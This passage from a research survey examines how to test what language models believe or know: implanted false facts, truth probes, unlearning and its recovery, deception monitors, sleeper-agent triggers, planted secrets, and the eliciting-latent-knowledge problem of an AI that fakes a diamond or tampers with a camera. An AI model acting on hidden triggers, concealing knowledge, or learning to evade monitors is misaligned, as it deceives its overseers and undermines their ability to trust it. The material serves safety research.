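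Prompting and fine-tuning both made the model act on the false claims in related tasks. But prompted models often abandoned a claim when another model argued against it or when the researchers told them to scrutinise their beliefs. Fine-tuned models mostly maintained the claim under the same challenges, unless it was blatantly false.

A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, didn't detect this difference. With either method, it usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The probe seems to have tracked something closer to what the model would say in the present context. It wasn't tracking truth, or belief if a belief has to survive a challenge.

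The researchers then ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 ordinary facts, and trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news events dated after the model's training data ended.

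But a probe can detect an implanted claim without detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for how normal a statement is. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. This is a version of the confusion between truth and common assertion, since ordinary-sounding claims are also the ones people tend to make. Fine-tuning can't fully resolve this confusion, because the 40,000 documents make the model believe a claim by making it common in the training data.

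Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B to believe any claim that appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions about new claims, the share of these responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on documents about 10,000 claims.

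The researchers used a Jacobian lens, a linear map that translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it points towards, to measure how strongly words like "false" and "mistaken" came up inside the model. In the original model, these words came up strongly when the tag held a false claim. In the trained model, they came up about as weakly as they did for true facts. Yet the trained model gave up the claim under challenge more readily than models fine-tuned on that claim alone, so the lack of an internal "false" signal did not guarantee a firm belief. The researchers had also fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss doubts that the trained model represents in a new way.

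Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further, rewarding it for using the claim without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate, but they caution that it also made the rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on almost the same thing they were measuring.

### From belief to action

If a model has a belief, we would expect it to guide what the model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a grid world where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. A second model used the agent's past moves to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is then

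(highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the action taken)

with both expectations calculated from the decoded belief. The gap is 0 if the agent takes the action that looks best given that belief.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the agent had to act immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded beliefs became less accurate. On new states, the probes' accuracy fell from 100 to 89.5 per cent for the key and from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent for the exact position. Reasoning seemed to help the agent use its information without giving it more accurate beliefs about the grid.

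The size of the gap may be unreliable because it depends on the estimated values. The value model predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four actions. A poor estimate of what the agent wanted may explain part of the larger gap before reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's preferred action. Adding a sentence that recommended its second choice succeeded in 62.5 per cent of cases, even when the agent had been at least 95 per cent confident. They also steered its activations towards a chosen action, at a place where a probe could predict quite well how decided the agent was. This worked only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. They didn't edit the agent's representation of the key, the door or its position, so the experiment doesn't show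 whether those beliefs drive its actions.

Two models can also make the same prediction but differ greatly in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose an ideal observer starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 after 1 head in 2 tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. But if the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the estimate rises to 14/20 = 0.70 in the first case and only to 33/58 = 0.57 in the second.

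Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction a belief's content and the amount of evidence it is worth its weight. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters by behaviour, giving each model some evidence, then new tosses, and measuring how far its prediction moved. If a is the influence that the old evidence still has, S is the influence of the new evidence and m is the number of new tosses, then

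weight = m × a/S

An ideal observer gives 64 tosses a weight of 64, however it learns about them. These models gave a list of 64 tosses a weight of 20 to 53, and a one-line summary of the same tosses a weight of 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When the models wrote down the counts while reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for either format.

Li and colleagues also steered models to make the prediction that a list of tosses would have produced. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed the effect, but an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. A probe that decoded only the prediction would not reveal this fragility, much as the truth probe did not reveal the difference between prompted and fine-tuned beliefs.

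A cheaper way to learn what a model believes is to ask it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much the answer reveals, again using only behaviour. For each of 500 cases in three areas (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and predicting social science experiments), they put 16 different prompts to each model. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then assumed that one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

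log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive and each prompt has its own α and β.

In the most capable models, z inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly. The answer to "how likely is this?" alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers, and the answers were less consistent with each other.

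This is good evidence that a capable model, when asked for a probability, usually gives an answer consistent with its other choices. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't lying, because z is whatever makes the answers consistent with each other. If a model told the same lie in response to all 16 prompts, the method would mistake the lie for the model's belief.

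## Which criterion can support a safety claim about what a model knows?

If a model tells the same lie however people ask the question, its answers alone won't reveal the lie. Its activations might, but what we need to find in them depends on the claim. To say that a monitor catches the model lying, a developer only needs a signal that reliably accompanies lies. Saying that the model has lost some dangerous knowledge requires more, because the developer has to rule out every practical way of getting the knowledge back.

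### "The model does not have this knowledge"

Developers sometimes try to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. A developer who has tried to remove the answer to a question cannot use mutual information to show that it is gone. The question determines the true answer, just as a large number determines its prime factors, so the activations of an injective network carry full information about the answer even if the network never learned it.

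A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because the probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information in h. It shows what one kind of probe, trained in one way, could extract. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested several unlearning methods on invented author biographies, news articles and hazardous knowledge. At each layer, they trained a new output layer to produce the forgotten answers, using 80 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. These probes often recovered much more than the models' ordinary answers revealed. When asked about the year of an event in the news, models from three of the methods each gave a wrong year, while a probe on layer 28 gave the right one.

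How much knowledge a probe found depended heavily on its task. One method, RMU, pushes activations for the unwanted material away from their usual values. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a model treated with RMU scored 31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 and 42.5 per cent for two other methods, so RMU seemed to have removed the most. Linear probes that answered multiple-choice questions had also found little. But when a probe had to write out the answer, it recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from models treated with the other methods. This probe was also essentially a linear map, from the activation to the vocabulary, so reporting that "linear probes failed" isn't enough without stating the task. A model can fail a multiple-choice test just by losing the ability to rank a few options.

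It is easy to see how outputs can hide information that activations contain. Suppose that moving the final activation along some direction adds the same amount c to the score of every token. The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and c cancels:

e^(sᵢ + c) / Σ e^(sⱼ + c) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

A direction in a network's activations can hold any amount of information without affecting the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues build a theorem on this idea. The theorem assumes random variation in the activation that is independent of the text, which a deterministic network doesn't have, but the basic argument works without that assumption.

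A probe can also succeed when the model no longer knows the facts. The 400 questions about the biographies to be forgotten cover only 20 authors, so a probe trained on most of them might learn enough about an author to guess some of the remaining answers. The natural baseline is a model that never learned the facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses this baseline to evaluate behaviour. It selected unlearned models that looked adequate on the training phrasings, then rephrased the questions. The unlearned models' average log-loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of models that had never learned them, which corresponds to giving the correct answers about 17 times the probability.

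Another test is to fine-tune the model briefly on a small part of the forgotten material and see whether it can reproduce the rest. The table shows how closely models reproduced the forgotten news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 56.3.

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
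| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

SimNPO's final score is higher than the original model's, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it already knew. This test therefore overestimates how much knowledge had survived. PARS, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, trains the model to defeat the best available probe at several layers. It did best here, but success against the probes used in training doesn't guarantee success against others.

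Mutual information arguably sets the right ideal, since only I(Z;h) = 0 rules out every possible decoder. That ideal is out of reach for whole activations. The practical substitute is usable information, with V containing every method an attacker has the resources to try. The safety claim is then only that nobody using these methods and resources could recover more from the model than from one that never had the knowledge.

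### "This monitor detects the state"

A monitor can rely on a variable that the model never uses, as long as the variable reliably accompanies the state the monitor is meant to detect. Similarly, a smoke alarm can detect a fire even though smoke doesn't cause fires.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a prompt set in 2024 instead of 2023. To build a detector, the team took short exchanges in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for the answer "no" from the average for "yes" and used the difference as a probe. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC over 0.99, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

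MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the triggered activations were so far from the normal ones that many directions would have separated them. So although the experiment is good evidence that the detector works on these models, it is poor evidence that the direction represents danger. The detector might still miss a trigger that moves the activations less.

A large part of the case for probes is that they take little compute. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 8 billion. Developers can therefore run such a probe on every response. They can't search for an algorithm and run interchange interventions on every response, and the model might act before they finished. Defenders of probes can also argue that a detector with known error rates is worth having even if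 nobody understands what it detects.

The survey lists early detection and triage among the appropriate uses of probes, and judging a model's alignment or safety among the inappropriate ones. This distinction makes sense because an alarm can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of deception from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, which may justify a closer look. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to 0.08 per cent.

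These error rates have to hold in deployment. Deception probes often fail when the kind of deception changes, and a threshold chosen on one set of conversations may be wrong for another. If developers penalise a model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to keep the behaviour without triggering the alarm. PARS shows that training against probes can make information harder to extract without removing all of it.

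### Four standards for belief

A deception monitor does not necessarily show what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief.

Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on claims the model should know about, such as "Paris is the capital of France". We can't test accuracy on contested claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Usable information suits this standard well. Herrmann and Levinstein want degrees of belief to do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual probability, and log-loss is such a rule. But accuracy on one kind of sentence isn't enough. When they added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of earlier belief probes fell from over 80 per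 cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

Values are coherent if they respect the logical relations between claims. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same value when its halves are swapped, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth, for instance by testing whether the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd add up to 1. Pohl and colleagues' invariance score can test whether an activation changes with the wording when the truth stays fixed, but usable information doesn't measure whether values respect logical relations. Suppose a probe always gives true claims a probability of 0.9 and their false negations 0.3. Its average log-loss is 0.33 bits, so it has about 0.67 bits of usable information out of a possible 1, even though each pair of probabilities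 adds up to 1.2.

Uniformity means that the same decoder works across subjects. Suppose h is 1 for true claims about cities and 0 for false ones, but the reverse for claims about numbers. Measured separately for each subject, I(Z;h) is 1 bit, but a decoder trained on cities would be wrong about every claim about numbers. A researcher can use usable information to test for uniformity by requiring one decoder to work for all subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience, since a model might track truth differently for each subject. But without uniformity, we couldn't use the decoder on questions whose answers we don't already know.

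Use means the representation guides the model's output as a belief should. No measure calculated only from Z and h can test this, because toy networks B and C have identical activations but differ in use.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered stability over time but left it off the list because they thought it was too early to require it. Safety claims may need it anyway. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted beliefs often collapsed when challenged while fine-tuned ones mostly didn't, yet a truth probe usually gave the same result for both.

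### "The model acts on this belief"

To support a safety claim about what a model knows, a researcher has to change one of the model's beliefs and see whether its decisions change accordingly. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If we edit the activations so that the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper instead. In another, editing the belief that 75 is bigger than 50 makes the model recommend a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one.

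These are better tests than asking the model whether the edited claim is true. An edit that only pushes the model towards the word "false" would pass that test, but it wouldn't explain why the model now recommends a newspaper.

Belief is harder to test this way than grammatical number. If we change a subject from singular to plural, we know which verb form to expect, but the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would behave very differently.

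The choice of edit matters as well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known psychological test in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A model that tracks Maxi's belief should predict that he will look in the blue cupboard. The textbook suggests shifting the encoded belief from blue to green and checking whether the model now answers "green". But the chocolate is actually in the green cupboard, so an edit that only destroyed the information about Maxi's belief could produce the same answer. Shifting the belief to a third cupboard would avoid this problem.

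*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers three scores for causal tests. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers remove a component. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they keep the component and replace everything else with reference values. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of controls. The controls need careful choice when the component is a belief, because we would expect a belief to affect many decisions. If the belief that it is raining affects the choice of clothes, the route and the picnic plans equally, its specificity for clothes is only a third when the other two are the controls. The controls should instead be decisions for which rain doesn't matter.

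Causal tests measure what would happen if someone changed the model, which is often what a safety team wants to know. Causal abstraction goes further by predicting the result of each swap. Parasite features can still make both methods misleading, so a claim about belief also needs control edits meant to produce arbitrary effects, which should fail.

### "The model knows something it does not say"

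To support a safety claim about what a model knows, a researcher needs a variable that follows the truth in cases where the model's answer doesn't. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. If a question has two correct candidates and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives a score of 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations does better than every score based on its output probabilities.

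One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about facts such as who someone's spouse is or who wrote a particular book, sampling 1,000 answers per question. A linear probe on the activations beat the best output-based score by 40 per cent on average, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one.

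Some of the gap between the probe and the output-based scores may come from training, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions while the scores used the model's probabilities directly. The probe also only has to recognise the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. The results suggest that models can fail to say things their activations help to identify, but not that the models were hiding anything.

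To study deliberate concealment, researchers can plant a secret in a model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers then recovered the word from the model's internals, and could check the result because they had chosen the word. The hints weaken this test, because a good human player might also guess the word from them. A baseline given only the hints would show how much the activations add.

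Researchers usually can't plant the truth, so they rely on probes trained on ordinary facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. When models played people from past eras, the direction that separated claims those people believed from claims they would have rejected was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a probe for truth or a probe for what a character would endorse would show what the model itself believes.

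### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hardest cases are those where humans can't tell what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The AI chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor may have inferred this to predict the footage.

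One remedy is to train a "reporter", which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels: a "direct translator", which gives the answer encoded in the predictor's activations, and a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would conclude from the footage.

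| Case | Diamond | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with a convincing fake | Gone | None (people would say "present") | Gone | Present |

When every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both score 100 per cent, so probe accuracy can't tell the two reporters apart. If people mislabel 2 cases in 100, the human simulator still scores 100 per cent because it reproduces their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 98, so choosing by accuracy would select the wrong reporter.

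Mutual information doesn't help either. Let T be whether the diamond is present and J what a person would conclude. If the predictor's internal state h determines both, I(T;h) and I(J;h) are each as high as possible. On the labelled cases, T and J are always equal, so the two values are the same. Both reporters read the same h, so measuring the information in h doesn't show how either reporter uses it.

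Criteria based on description length or ease of extraction could favour the human simulator over the honest reporter if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty for complexity, which might favour the honest reporter because it doesn't need a model of human reasoning. But the honest reporter must translate the predictor's concepts into ours, and that translation may keep getting more complex as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not.

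Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, such as the finished footage. In one counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. Better labels help, for example when people tamper themselves and label the results, but only with tricks that people can think of.

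The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a prize competition for solutions to this problem, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes, but most of the submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly reward true answers about it. A model that gives the answers its evaluators would accept gets as much reward as an honest one.

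The theorem doesn't imply that dishonest models are likely, or rule out training that uses activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model generalised as intended, this could bring its answers closer to the truth. But the theorem raises the worry that the model might still be simulating an evaluator, only a better one.

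Held-out tests can separate the two reporters even though labels alone can't. Experimenters could stage thefts that fool the people who label the footage, keep that footage out of the training data, and test the reporter on it. If every test case fools people, the direct translator scores 100 per cent and the human simulator scores 0. A pass is only evidence about the kinds of deception the experimenters could construct, so it may not carry over to a plan that no human would have thought of.

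Causal tests could distinguish a variable for the truth from a variable for what people will think, because editing each should have different effects. Editing the variable for whether the diamond is present should change the model's prediction of what a scale under the pedestal would show. If the experimenter instead edits the variable for what people believe, the model should change its prediction of what they say but not of what the scale shows. Showing only that the model uses a variable isn't enough, because it may use both. This test would work even where no human knows whether the diamond is there, although someone would first have to find both variables.

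### Is there one scale of evidence?

van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence about a model's cognition into three levels. Behavioural evidence concerns what the model does, representational evidence what its activations encode, and mechanistic evidence whether the model uses that information. They consider mechanistic evidence the strongest, and they list none for any of the capacities they examine in agents studied during interaction. Okcu and colleagues' grid-world experiment is a start, but claims about agents clearly have less support than claims about models that only answer questions.

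This scale is close to the three levels of Baker and colleagues, except that they don't treat higher levels as more correct. Their view seems the better guide for safety claims. A claim that a model acts on a belief calls for mechanistic evidence, but a monitor can work without it. A claim that a model lacks some knowledge needs more than proof that the model doesn't use one variable, because the knowledge could be stored elsewhere. Behavioural evidence can even be decisive, since if a model outputs the supposedly forgotten fact when the prompt doesn't contain it and a lucky guess is unlikely, the knowledge is still there.

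The table gives the least evidence that each claim seems to need.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Main way of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not have this knowledge | Strong probes, new phrasings and brief fine-tuning recover no more than they do from a model that never learned it | Someone finds a better way to extract it |
| This monitor detects the state | Acceptable error rates on cases like those in deployment, with a threshold fixed in advance | The signal and the state come apart in deployment |
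| The model acts on this belief | Edits to the variable change several kinds of decision in the way the belief should, and control edits do not | The edit controls the output by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| The model knows something it does not say | The variable follows the truth in new cases where the model's answer and a human's conclusion are both wrong | The variable follows something else that matched the truth in every test |
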